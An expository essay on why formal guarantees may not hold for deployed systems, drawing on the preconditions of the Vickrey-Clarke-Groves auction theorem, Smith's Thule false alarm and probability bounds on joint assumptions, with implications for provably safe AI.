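# Formal guarantees that deployed systems cannot reach: lessons from auction theory for provably safe AI

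## What a formal guarantee says about a real system

In a second-price auction, buyers submit sealed bids for a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so someone who bids 10 against a best rival bid of 8 pays 8. Because a winner's own bid never sets the price, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. William Vickrey published this result in 1961. Economists later extended the design to sales of many different items at once, under the name Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, and the theorem about honest bidding still held. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) sets out to explain why the VCG mechanism was so popular with academics but remained largely unused in its most general form. Facebook later adopted it for selling advertisements.

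The theorem is mathematically correct. It is a formal guarantee, a proof that any system fitting a certain description has a certain property. Engineers want such guarantees for vehicle controllers and operating systems, and some AI researchers hope to prove that an AI system will do no harm. But the system people rely on may not match the description, and then the proof does not apply to it.

### From the model to the system

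*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines precisely how a guarantee about a model relates to a guarantee about a real system. The paper studies cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars, in which software senses and acts on the physical world, but its definitions apply equally well to auctions. A model is a mathematical description of a system. An abstract guarantee is a property that someone has proved of the model. An operational guarantee is the same property, true of the real system in its real surroundings. The theorem's conclusion applies to the real system only if that system meets certain preconditions, which the paper calls assumptions.

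Write *m* for the model and *x* for the material its designers worked from, such as training data or calibration logs. Write *w* for the real system and *e* for the environment in which it runs. Then:

(*m*, *x* have the abstract guarantee) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* meet the preconditions) ⇒ (*w*, *e* have the operational guarantee)

A mathematician can settle the first bracket without examining the real system. The second involves the real system and its environment, so work on the model alone can't settle it. One example from Li and colleagues is the precondition of "no distribution shift", which requires the data a running system receives to follow the same statistical distribution as the data its designers used to train and calibrate it. Engineers can't deduce that this holds, but they can test for it by comparing the two sets of data.

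If a precondition is false, the theorem yields no conclusion about the real system, which may still be safe for some other reason. This matters when preconditions are monitored to warn of danger. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built monitors that estimate, while a machine is running, how likely it is that each precondition still holds. To predict danger from these estimates, they also had to require that violations of the preconditions usually go together with real failures.

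### Smith's point about proofs and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because the equipment was new, international tension was fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals.

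Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) discussed this case in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He saw no reason to think that a proof that the station's software was correct would have prevented the false alarm. Programmers use a model of the world to write both the program and its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. A proof of correctness shows that the two agree, and Smith thought "relative consistency" would be a more honest name for this. The proof does not show that the model fits the world, and Smith said there was no theory at all of that fit. The designers at Thule had left the moon out of their model, so a proof built on that model would have left it out too. Simulation has the same limitation, since programmers build the simulated world from the model.

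Smith also described a gap between a specification and what its author wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to factor numbers and specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The proof of correctness is valid, but the program is useless. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, −1 and −14 still pass.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which presents a framework for constraining AI agents, has separate names for these two gaps. Fidelity means that a system's internal record remains a valid description of the world, and adequacy means that obeying the rules on that record is enough to secure the protection people wanted. The moonrise was a failure of fidelity, and the factors 1 and 14 were a failure of adequacy. The paper writes the link between record and world as a mathematical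 relation, which goes somewhat beyond what Smith thought available in 1985. But its theorem about safety in the world assumes both fidelity and adequacy, so somebody still has to find out whether the hotel really charged what the record shows.

### Three ways to miss

A correct theorem can fail to protect anyone for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

The simplest case is a single false precondition. The design at Thule assumed that only missiles would produce a certain kind of strong radar echo. Once engineers know that the moon produces such echoes too, they can add it to the model. The guarantee is then achievable again until someone finds something else the model omits.

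A worse case is when each precondition is often true but they are never all true together. Smith describes such a dilemma. Designers can prove very little about human behaviour, so anyone who wants a proof about a warning system has a reason to keep people out of its decisions. But people caught the moonrise error, which is a reason to keep them involved for safety. Many systems run without human judgement and many allow a human override, but no system can do both. Checking each precondition separately, against examples that satisfy it, will never reveal this conflict. The conflict may be logical, or it may only reflect what people can build and afford.

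Finally, the preconditions may all hold at once, but only where nobody needs the guarantee. Ruchkin and colleagues mention a controller that engineers have verified only for sensors with zero measurement noise. A monitor would reject the zero-noise model on almost every real machine. The guarantee holds in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Similarly, the known weaknesses of VCG auctions, including very low revenue, never occur when every bidder regards the items as substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never lowers demand for another. But sellers turn to package auctions largely because some bidders do not regard the items as substitutes.

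A guarantee is structurally unreachable when no deployment of the kind people wanted it for can meet all its preconditions at once. The noiseless controller is one example, and if Smith is right about the dilemma, another is a warning system that must both exclude human judgement and depend on it. Improving one precondition at a time does not help in such cases. Other tensions are less severe, such as the one Ruchkin and colleagues report, where a model is harder to verify when it covers more of a machine's real behaviour. They started with a simple model and widened it step by step for as long as verification succeeded.

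### How ten good preconditions can add up to nothing

Suppose a theorem has ten preconditions and each holds in 90% of deployments. If they are independent, all ten hold in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of deployments. If they are not independent, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

It is easiest to see with 100 deployments. Each precondition fails in 10 of them. If all ten preconditions fail in the same 10 deployments, the other 90 are fine. If each fails in a different 10, the failures cover all 100 and the theorem applies nowhere. The general rule, which goes back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, is

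max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that precondition i holds. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, describes these bounds as the best possible for someone who knows only the separate probabilities. As Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out, the lower bound is zero whenever the average probability is at most 1 − 1/n. Ten preconditions at 90% sit exactly on that line.

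Salako's formulas also show that, with the same ten preconditions, at least nine hold in at least half of all deployments, however the preconditions depend on one another. A theorem that requires all ten guarantees nothing when only nine hold, though nine may look reassuring in an audit.

The range closes quickly as the separate figures improve:

| Each of ten preconditions holds in | All ten hold, at worst | If independent | At best |
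|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of deployments | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

Where a real case falls in the range depends on why preconditions fail. A snowstorm, for example, can both blind a camera and make the road slippery. A common cause like this concentrates the failures in the same deployments, which raises the joint probability above 35%. If meeting one precondition makes another harder to meet, the failures spread across more deployments and the joint probability falls. It reaches zero when the two preconditions exclude each other, which makes the guarantee structurally unreachable. For two preconditions, the true joint probability minus the product is exactly their covariance. Multiplying the percentages therefore underestimates the joint probability when failures share a cause and overestimates it, which is the riskier error, when preconditions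 trade off.

Common causes are a problem for backups, because they can make a backup fail along with the part it is meant to replace. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran AI agents through 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which either failed. These were failures of agents rather than of preconditions, but they are a reason not to assume that parts fail independently just because they have different names.

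People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, face the same choice of how to combine confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies confidence in the sub-claims when they are independent and the reasoning is strictly deductive. For looser reasoning, it takes the doubt about a claim (one minus the confidence) to be at most the sum of the doubts about its sub-claims, and describes this as sound though often highly conservative. Ten sub-claims at 90% have doubts that sum to 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero, as in the table. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both methods to arguments about advanced AI. Ruchkin and colleagues also combined their monitors by multiplying, among other ways, assuming that the preconditions were conditionally independent. In trials on a mountain car and an underwater vehicle,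 the combined monitors predicted safety better than the individual ones did, so multiplying can work, at least on systems of that size.

### What a false precondition does to a proved risk

Some theorems come with a number, such as a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The probability of harm splits into harm that occurs while all the preconditions hold and harm that occurs while at least one of them fails. The second part cannot exceed the probability that one fails, and so

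P(harm) ≤ P(harm and preconditions hold) + P(some precondition fails)

If a proof puts the first term at one in a million, and there is a 2% chance that some precondition is false, the bound on total risk is 2.0001%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the bound only to 2.0000001%, while halving the chance of a false precondition lowers it to about 1%. With figures like these, almost any effort put into strengthening the proof would do more good if it went into checking the preconditions.

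The 2% is a ceiling on the risk. The actual risk depends on how often harm follows once a precondition has failed, which the theorem does not cover. If harm follows one time in a hundred, the total risk is about one in 5,000, some 200 times the proved figure.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same arithmetic to scientific estimates of catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe occurring and A is the argument being sound, then P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A). Their example is a report that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a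 statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which implies that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

Their notion of a flaw is broader than a false precondition and includes errors in the background theory, the model and the calculations. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all the doubt about the calculations but doesn't reduce the doubt about the theory or the model. This is Smith's point, expressed in terms of probability.

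Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could as easily lower an ordinary risk estimate as raise it. When the claimed probability is already tiny, however, practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. Every argument might contain a flaw, so some doubt always remains, but they reply that a second, independent argument reduces it and that what is left may be acceptable given the stakes.

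### What researchers write down

Using the bound requires a list of the preconditions and an idea of how often they fail. Li and colleagues have gathered evidence about the list. They collected 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, 43 of them on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checking and correcting a system while it operates). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from these papers, leaving out assumptions too vague to be false. They then tagged each assumption with one or more subjects, for a total of 637 tags.

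Modelling assumptions, which cover how the system is abstracted and how far the model is valid, made up 53.8% of the tags. External constraints, such as the behaviour of other agents, made up 19.0%, physical conditions 18.7%, and sensing and perception together 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even in papers that used such networks. At Thule, the system misinterpreted its sensor readings of the moonrise, so that failure belongs to sensing and perception, the category these papers mention least.

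Some of the imbalance may come from the survey's method. Li and colleagues warn that their broad tag for abstraction may have included assumptions about sensors, that their search terms probably favoured modelling and verification, and that page limits may have led authors to leave assumptions out. The survey also counts the assumptions that papers state, not how often those assumptions hold in practice. The 8.5% figure therefore doesn't show whether engineers test their sensors, since they may do so thoroughly without writing about it.

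## Listing what a theorem assumes: the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction

Authors often leave a theorem's preconditions out of its statement. Ausubel and Milgrom state in one sentence that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every bidder in the VCG mechanism, meaning it is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other bidders do. They bring up budgets and private values several pages later, among the mechanism's weaknesses. To find all the preconditions, a reader has to go through the proof and ask what would make each line false.

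### The rules

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, argued the single-item case by considering what a dishonest bid could change. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder. Bidding 12 instead changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 10 and 12. If it is 11, she wins and pays 11 for something worth 10. Bidding 7 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 7 and 10. If it is 8, she misses a profit of 2. The argument holds whatever her rivals plan to bid, and Vickrey thought it a great advantage that bidders could stop studying one another.

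In the VCG mechanism for several items, each bidder *i* reports a value v̂ᵢ for every package she might win. The auctioneer then chooses the allocation x* with the highest total reported value:

x* = the allocation x that maximises v̂₁(x₁) + … + v̂ₙ(xₙ)

Each bidder pays the loss that her presence causes the others:

pᵢ = αᵢ − (total value the other bidders report for what they get under x*)

Here αᵢ is the highest total value the other bidders could get if bidder *i* were absent. In the single-item auction with bids of 10 and 8, the loser would get a value of 8 if the winner were absent but gets 0 with her there, so the winner pays 8.

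With two items the calculation takes a little longer. Suppose two bidders report these values:

| | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Bidder 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 |

Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields 10 + 8 = 18. The opposite split yields 13, giving both items to bidder 1 yields 14, and giving both to bidder 2 yields 13, so the auctioneer chooses the first split. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have had both items, worth 13 to her. She gets 8, so bidder 1 pays 13 − 8 = 5. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would have had 14 instead of 10, so bidder 2 pays 14 − 10 = 4. If the reports are true, bidder 1 profits by 5 and bidder 2 by 4.

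### The proof, one line at a time

Take any bidder and hold the other bidders' reports fixed. Write v for her true values, W(x) for the total value the others report for what they get under allocation x, and α for the total they could have had without her. If she tells the truth, the outcome is allocation x* and payment p*. If she reports something else, it is x̂ and p̂. Ausubel and Milgrom's proof then runs as follows:

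1. Her payoff from the false report is v(x̂) − p̂.
2. By the payment rule, this equals v(x̂) + W(x̂) − α.
3. This is at most the maximum of v(x) + W(x) over all allocations x, minus α.
4. That maximum is v(x*) + W(x*), so the limit is v(x*) + W(x*) − α.
5. By the payment rule again, this equals v(x*) − p*, her payoff from the truth.

The key step is line 2, where the payment rule makes her payoff equal to the total value of the allocation minus α, which she cannot influence. She therefore does best when the total is as high as possible, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total if she reports her true values. For bidder 1 in the example, α is 13 and the highest total is 18, so she cannot earn more than 5, whatever she reports. If she claims that the pair is worth 20, she wins both items and earns 14 + 0 − 13 = 1.

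Each line holds for a real auction only under certain conditions. Line 3 needs almost nothing, because x̂ is one of the allocations over which the maximum runs. The other lines and the set-up need a good deal more:

| Precondition | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Private values | v stays the same whatever the other bidders know or report |
| Costless valuation | The bidder knows v at the start, and line 1 subtracts nothing for finding it out |
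| Independent action | The others' reports stay fixed, and line 1 includes no bribes |
| One identity per bidder | She wrote none of the reports that make up W and α |
| Payoff equal to value minus payment | Line 1 |
| A single isolated sale | Line 1 leaves out gains and losses in other dealings |
| An honest auctioneer | Lines 2 and 5 put the formula in place of the actual payment |
| Complete package values | Line 4 needs a truthful report covering every package |
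| No budget limit | Line 1 needs her to be able to pay, and line 4 needs her to be able to bid her true values |
| Exact optimisation | Line 4 needs the best allocation, and a nearly best one won't do |

The private-values assumption may be the hardest of these to spot, since it enters the proof only through the notation v. Suppose two oil companies bid for the same tract and each has its own geological survey. A company that learned of its rival's promising survey would raise its estimate of the tract, so it has no fixed v to report. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, generalised the VCG mechanism so that it stays efficient in such cases if a single number can represent each buyer's information. When the information has several dimensions, they found that no auction is efficient in general. Ausubel and Milgrom add that telling the truth is no longer a dominant strategy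 even in the generalised version. It is best only if the other bidders tell the truth too.

Computers can help list a theorem's assumptions, up to a point. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, present a machine-checked proof of Vickrey's theorem and list among the benefits of such proofs that a computer makes no hidden assumptions. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) describes an earlier project that checked basic properties of VCG, such as that prices are never negative and that the auctioneer divides the goods properly. Language models have since greatly reduced the effort involved. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, reports 20 economics and computation papers fully translated into the proof language Lean, each with an account of any extra assumptions the translation required.

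But a checker lists only what somebody wrote down as a premise. If a payoff is defined as "value minus payment", budgets never appear among the premises, because the definition already excludes them. Likewise, if an auction is defined as starting with a fixed list of bidders, false names never appear. Garg notes that Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement means what the paper's author intended, and that errors are most common in the translation from the paper to the formal statement. So the reader has to check the definitions as well as the premises.

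### A bidder with $1.2 billion

Much can go wrong when just one precondition on the list, such as the one about budgets, is false. Ausubel and Milgrom consider an auction of two identical spectrum licences in which each bidder has $1.2 billion to spend. Company A values one licence at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion. Company B wants one licence and values it at $800 million. Company C also wants only one and values it at either $1.1 billion or nothing, depending on whether it can get a substitute elsewhere, but A doesn't know which.

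Without budgets, A would report $1 billion for one licence and $2 billion for both. If C bids nothing, A wins both licences. If C bids $1.1 billion, A wins one. A pays $800 million in either case, which is well within its budget.

Now suppose that the budget stops A from bidding more than $1.2 billion for any package. It can no longer report its true value for the pair, so it bids $1.2 billion for the pair and has to decide what to bid for a single licence. The payment formula gives these results:

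| A's bid for one licence | If C bids nothing | If C bids $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below $400 million | Wins both, profit $1.2 billion | Wins nothing |
| Between $400 million and $800 million | Wins one, profit $1 billion | Wins nothing |
| Above $800 million | Wins one, profit $1 billion | Wins one, profit $200 million |

A's best bid is low against one version of C and high against the other. A therefore has no dominant strategy and must again guess what C will do, which the mechanism was supposed to make unnecessary. The proof fails at line 4 because, although the maximum still exists, A can't submit the report that would lead the auctioneer to it.

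An auctioneer cannot easily check this precondition, even afterwards. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, recalls advising a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, just as someone who valued the licence at that amount would have, so the seller had no way of knowing that it was worth more to him.

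### Matching Rothkopf's objections to the list

Well before 2007, Michael Rothkopf, a specialist in auction design, was asking why people so seldom used Vickrey's design. In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) studied the single-item version, which needs no package bids or difficult optimisation. They concluded that bidders' fear of cheating was an important reason, and that bidders' reasons not to reveal their true values mattered even more. These are failures of two assumptions on the list above, that the auctioneer is honest and that the sale is isolated.

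The design was less rare than they supposed. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces second-price sales of postage stamps by mail back to 1893, when a firm in Northampton, Massachusetts, offered each lot at a small advance over the second-highest bid. A New York dealer explained in 1897 that someone who bid $10 when the next-highest bid was $2 would pay $2.10. By one collector's estimate, at least several hundred firms had run such sales before Vickrey published. Lucking-Reiley still agreed that the format was rare in the economy as a whole. The stamp trade suggests that dealers can use the format when one or two of its preconditions are doubtful, provided they sell one cheap lot at a time, but it is weak evidence about sales of packages worth billions.

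Rothkopf's 2007 paper is about the general mechanism, which he had never known anyone to use in real commerce. His bulleted list has twelve entries, and counting his two kinds of revenue deficiency separately makes thirteen. Most of them break a precondition, but some concern goals that lie outside the theorem:

| Rothkopf's reason | Precondition broken, or goal outside the theorem |
|---|---|
| Other equilibria exist that are worse for the seller | Goal: a unique prediction |
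| Preparing a bid costs money | Costless valuation |
| The number of packages grows exponentially | Complete package values |
| Finding the best allocation may take too much computation | Exact optimisation |
| Bidders have limited capital | No budget limit |
| Bids disclose confidential information | A single isolated sale; also a goal, privacy |
| The seller submits false bids | An honest auctioneer |
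| Competing bidders conspire | Independent action |
| Buyers conspire with sellers in a two-sided market | Independent action |
| One bidder uses several names | One identity per bidder |
| The auction is one of a series | A single isolated sale |
| A two-sided market runs at a loss | Goal: a balanced budget |
| The seller earns too little for the result to be stable | Goal: adequate revenue |

None of the thirteen is about private values, so even this hostile list is incomplete.

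The two kinds of objection have different remedies. If a precondition is false, somebody may be able to make it true, for example by verifying bidders' identities. But an auction can satisfy every precondition and still miss a goal the theorem doesn't cover, such as raising revenue. With some combinations of bidders, the payment formula sets a price of zero for valuable licences.

Rothkopf's point about other equilibria is an example of a gap that can exist even when all the preconditions hold. A dominant strategy has to be at least as good as the alternatives, but it need not be better. Suppose the item's value to one bidder is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and its value to her rival anything from 5 to 10. When her value is below 5, she is sure to lose, so she earns the same whether or not she bids. The seller's expected revenue is 4.58 if she always bids honestly, but 3.33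 if she doesn't bid when her value is below 5. The theorem doesn't imply that she will choose the option that is better for the seller, and if bidding has even a tiny cost, she will choose the other one.

The effort of working out a value is a more serious problem. Rothkopf cites a model by Larson and Sandholm in which bidders can improve their estimates by putting more effort into them, and can also put effort into estimating their rivals' values. They found no reasonable equilibrium in dominant strategies, even for a single item. A company would presumably pay for a survey only if it had some chance of winning, and that chance depends on the competition. The work also grows quickly when bidders have to value packages of items. Two items make 3 possible packages, ten make 1,023 and thirty make more than a billion. Rothkopf acknowledges that researchers have found ways to reduce this work,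 such as concise languages for writing bids and procedures that ask only for the values that matter.

Two of the objections concern the assumption that the sale is isolated. In one of Rothkopf's examples, a construction company wins a government contract with an honest bid of $100 million, the next bid is $150 million, and the government opens the bids in public. The company's banks, its unions and the local licensing boards now know that it is due a profit of $50 million. It could have negotiated with them from a stronger position had it bid more than its true cost. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn had modelled this in 1990 and found that if third parties capture a share of the revealed gain, bidders adjust their bids so that, on average, the auctioneer pays for it. Publishing the gap between the two bids can also embarrass a government, as happened when New Zealand sold spectrum. Encryption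 could in principle hide the bids, but Rothkopf knew of no auction that had used it this way and no practical scheme for the general mechanism.

In the other example, Alice, who mixes concrete, needs one ton of sand before Wednesday and values it at $1,000. Bob will auction a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday, both by Vickrey's rules. If Alice expects to get Tuesday's ton for $600, she shouldn't pay more than $600 on Monday, so her best bid on Monday depends on what she thinks of Tuesday's competition. Vickrey had already worked out a case in which a seller offers two identical items one after the other to N similar bidders who want one each, and every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely. In the first sale, each bidder should bid (N − 2)/(N − 1) of her value, which is half with three bidders and 90% with eleven. Everyone therefore bids below their value in the first sale,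 even though honest bidding would be a dominant strategy if that sale were held on its own.

Collusion and false names get around line 1 or line 2. Rothkopf imagines two bidders who value an item at $100 and $90. The first bids $100 and offers the second a bribe to bid no more than $10. If the second bids $90 anyway, she still loses and gets no bribe, so she has no reason to cheat. In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, the first bidder would have to bid $10 to get the low price, and the second could then take the item for $11. In Rothkopf's example of false names, a bidder who would have paid $2 for a package of three items poses as three people who want one item each, and pays nothing.

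Vickrey saw several of these problems in 1961. He stated that his argument required that bidders not collude. He worried about a "shill" who would put in a late bid just under the highest one, and suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids. For markets with many buyers and sellers, he wrote that the agency running his scheme would have to pay sellers more than it collected from buyers, and he doubted that anyone would put it into practice. Later researchers had to rediscover some of this, perhaps because the theorem is much easier to remember than its conditions.

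When reviewers asked Rothkopf which of the thirteen reasons mattered most, he compared the question to asking which of 13 bullets had killed a victim, and said the answer depends on the setting. He accepted that VCG could be a useful approximation in some situations, and that computerised bidding agents might avoid some of the problems. He objected to research that sacrifices everything else to preserve the dominant strategy.

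### Why a better mechanism is hard to find

In the 1970s economists proved that almost no other mechanism keeps honest bidding and efficient outcomes while avoiding these drawbacks. A mechanism is strategy-proof when truth-telling is a dominant strategy for everyone, and efficient when its outcome has the highest possible total value.

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) showed that the mechanisms with both properties are exactly those that Theodore Groves had proposed. A Groves mechanism pays each participant the total value that the others report for the outcome, adjusted by an amount that depends only on the others' reports. VCG adjusts the payment by subtracting α. Paying every bidder another 100, or charging everyone 100 to enter, would not change their incentives. But VCG is the only Groves mechanism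 in which losers neither pay nor receive anything. Lecture notes from Brown University, *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, reach the same conclusion by requiring that nobody loses by taking part and that the auctioneer doesn't pay people to participate.

The early proofs assumed that participants could hold a very wide range of values, so a narrower range might have allowed other mechanisms. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) showed that the result still holds whenever the set of possible values is smoothly connected, meaning that one can turn any member of the set into any other by a gradual, smooth change without leaving the set. Every convex set meets this condition, because one can move between any two members by mixing them in steadily changing proportions.

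An auction of one item shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the best rival bid is 8 and a bidder's value rises from 0 to 10. Below 8 she loses, pays nothing and has a payoff of zero. Above 8 she must win, because the outcome must be efficient. Her payoff must then rise by exactly 1 for each extra unit of value. At any other rate, the price would vary with her report, and she could gain by reporting a different winning value. Her payoff at 10 is therefore 2, so she pays 8.

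This argument fails if the values in between are impossible. Suppose the item can be worth only 0 or 10 to her. A seller could charge her 9.50 when she wins, and she would still have no reason to lie, whichever value she holds. Holmström gives an example in which uniqueness fails because the set isn't smoothly connected. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient mechanism with the highest revenue for sets with gaps of this kind. A seller can use this exception only by ruling out the values in between in advance.

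Holmström called his theorem a negative result. The payments in a Groves mechanism need not sum to zero, and he concluded that anyone who insists on these incentives "has to be content with Groves' scheme". So some of Rothkopf's complaints apply to the combination of goals rather than to VCG's particular design. Krishna and Perry showed that VCG already raises the most revenue of any efficient mechanism that gives bidders a reason to be honest and to take part. Rothkopf cites this result, as do Ausubel and Milgrom.

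Relaxing the honesty requirement doesn't help the seller either. Ausubel and Milgrom consider mechanisms in which honest bidding only has to be each bidder's best choice on average, given correct beliefs about the others. If bidders' values are statistically independent and the set of possible values is smoothly connected and includes zero, every such mechanism that is always efficient and charges losers nothing has the same expected revenue as VCG. Under these conditions, a seller can expect more revenue only by charging losers or by sometimes allocating the goods inefficiently.

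## Testing whether the preconditions can hold together

Each of the ten preconditions on the VCG list holds in some auction, but a seller who wants the theorem's protection needs all ten to hold in the same auction, and that auction must be worth holding. Four kinds of conflict can prevent this. An impossibility theorem may rule out the combination. Meeting the preconditions may take more work than anyone can do. The auction may work well only in settings where the seller has little use for it. Finally, the people who run it may be able to gain by breaking the rules without being detected.

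### A market that cannot pay its own way

In the auctions described so far, only the buyers had private values. In a two-sided market, the sellers have them too. Suppose an item is worth c to its owner and v to a buyer. Ideally, the item would change hands whenever v is greater than c, both sides would do best by reporting honestly, nobody would lose by taking part, and the trade would need no outside money. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no trading procedure can achieve all four if v and c are private and independent, each can fall anywhere within its own range, and the two ranges overlap.

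VCG achieves the first three. Its payment rule charges the buyer c, the value the owner gives up, and pays the owner v, the value the buyer gains. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.5 (in millions of dollars, say), the buyer pays 0.5, the owner receives 0.8, and the exchange has to find the missing 0.3, which is the whole gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected deficit is

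∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6

Changing the payment rule can't shrink this shortfall. A buyer with value v trades whenever c is below v, which happens with probability v. Honesty requires her expected payoff to rise with her value at a rate equal to that probability, just as a winner's payoff had to rise by 1 per unit of value in the single-item argument for VCG's uniqueness. Her expected payoff can't be negative when v is 0, so it must be at least v²/2 for every v, which averages 1/6. By symmetry, the owner must also expect at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so someone else has to supply at least 1/6.

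An exchange without a subsidy has to give up something else. It could fix the price at 0.5 and let the two sides take it or leave it. This procedure is honest, voluntary and self-financing, but it misses trades such as one between a buyer at 0.8 and an owner at 0.6, and it captures only three quarters of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best self-financing procedure, which allows a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 0.25, captures about 84%.

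Their theorem also has preconditions. It doesn't apply if v is always above 0.5 and c always below it, because the fixed price of 0.5 then achieves all four aims. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) considers sales in which only the buyers have private values, and VCG runs no deficit in those sales. A government that sells unused spectrum therefore avoids the conflict, though companies that want to trade licences with one another generally don't.

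### Twenty items and a million packages

Line 4 of the VCG proof requires each bidder's value for every package and the best possible allocation. Twenty items make 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 packages. A bidder who spent one minute valuing each would need more than eight years of full-time work. A company with a formula for its values could compute them, but the auctioneer would still have to find the best of about 95 trillion ways to divide 20 items among five bidders. To calculate the payments, she would then have to solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out.

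Those repeated calculations are hard to avoid. Lahaie and Parkes measured how much information it takes to verify that a VCG outcome is correct. When each bidder wants only one item, the payments add nothing to the information needed to verify the allocation. When there are several units of each good, the payments can add a great deal, and in some of these cases no method does much better than rerunning the whole procedure without each bidder in turn.

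The allocation problem is also NP-hard. A method that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would do the same for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. According to Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, guaranteeing an allocation within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of items of the best possible value is just as hard.

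An auctioneer might reasonably settle for a good allocation instead of the best one. In a VCG auction, this reduces efficiency, as it would in most kinds of engineering, but it also removes bidders' reason to report their values honestly.

Suppose a computer accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that is compatible with those already accepted, and so on. Ann wants items A and B together and values the pair at 10. Ben wants only A, Cara wants only B, and each values it at 8. If all three bid honestly, the computer accepts Ann's bid and has nothing left for the others, so the total value is 10 when 16 was possible. Now suppose Ben claims that A is worth 11 to him. The computer accepts his bid first, has to reject Ann's, and gives B to Cara. The others get 8 instead of the 10 they would have had without Ben, so he pays 2 for something worth 8 to him.

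This lie would not always benefit Ben. If Cara had not taken part, he would have paid 10 for A and lost 2. His best bid now depends on what Cara does, so he has no dominant strategy.

Nisan and Ronen prove that this problem is close to universal. The payment formula still ties a bidder's payoff to the total value, so she gains from any lie that leads the computer to a better allocation. They show that an auction using this formula with a suboptimal allocation method can be truthful only if it sometimes denies an item to the only bidder who wants it. For example, selling everything as a single lot is fast and truthful, but if 20 bidders each want a different item and value it at 10, one of them gets all 20 items and the sale produces a total value of 10 out of a possible 200. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the result extends to randomised methods or to cases where values have an upper limit.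 The result also applies only to auctions with VCG-style payments, and researchers have found a few truthful auctions of other types.

Since a bidder's only reason to lie in such an auction is to help the computer find a better allocation, Nisan and Ronen propose letting her help openly. Ben would report his true value of 8 and ask the computer to also try a bid of 11. The computer would then find and adopt an allocation worth 16 at the reported values. This guarantee is weaker than making truth-telling a dominant strategy. A bidder has no reason to lie as long as she doesn't know of a situation in which a lie would do better than the truth plus a request.

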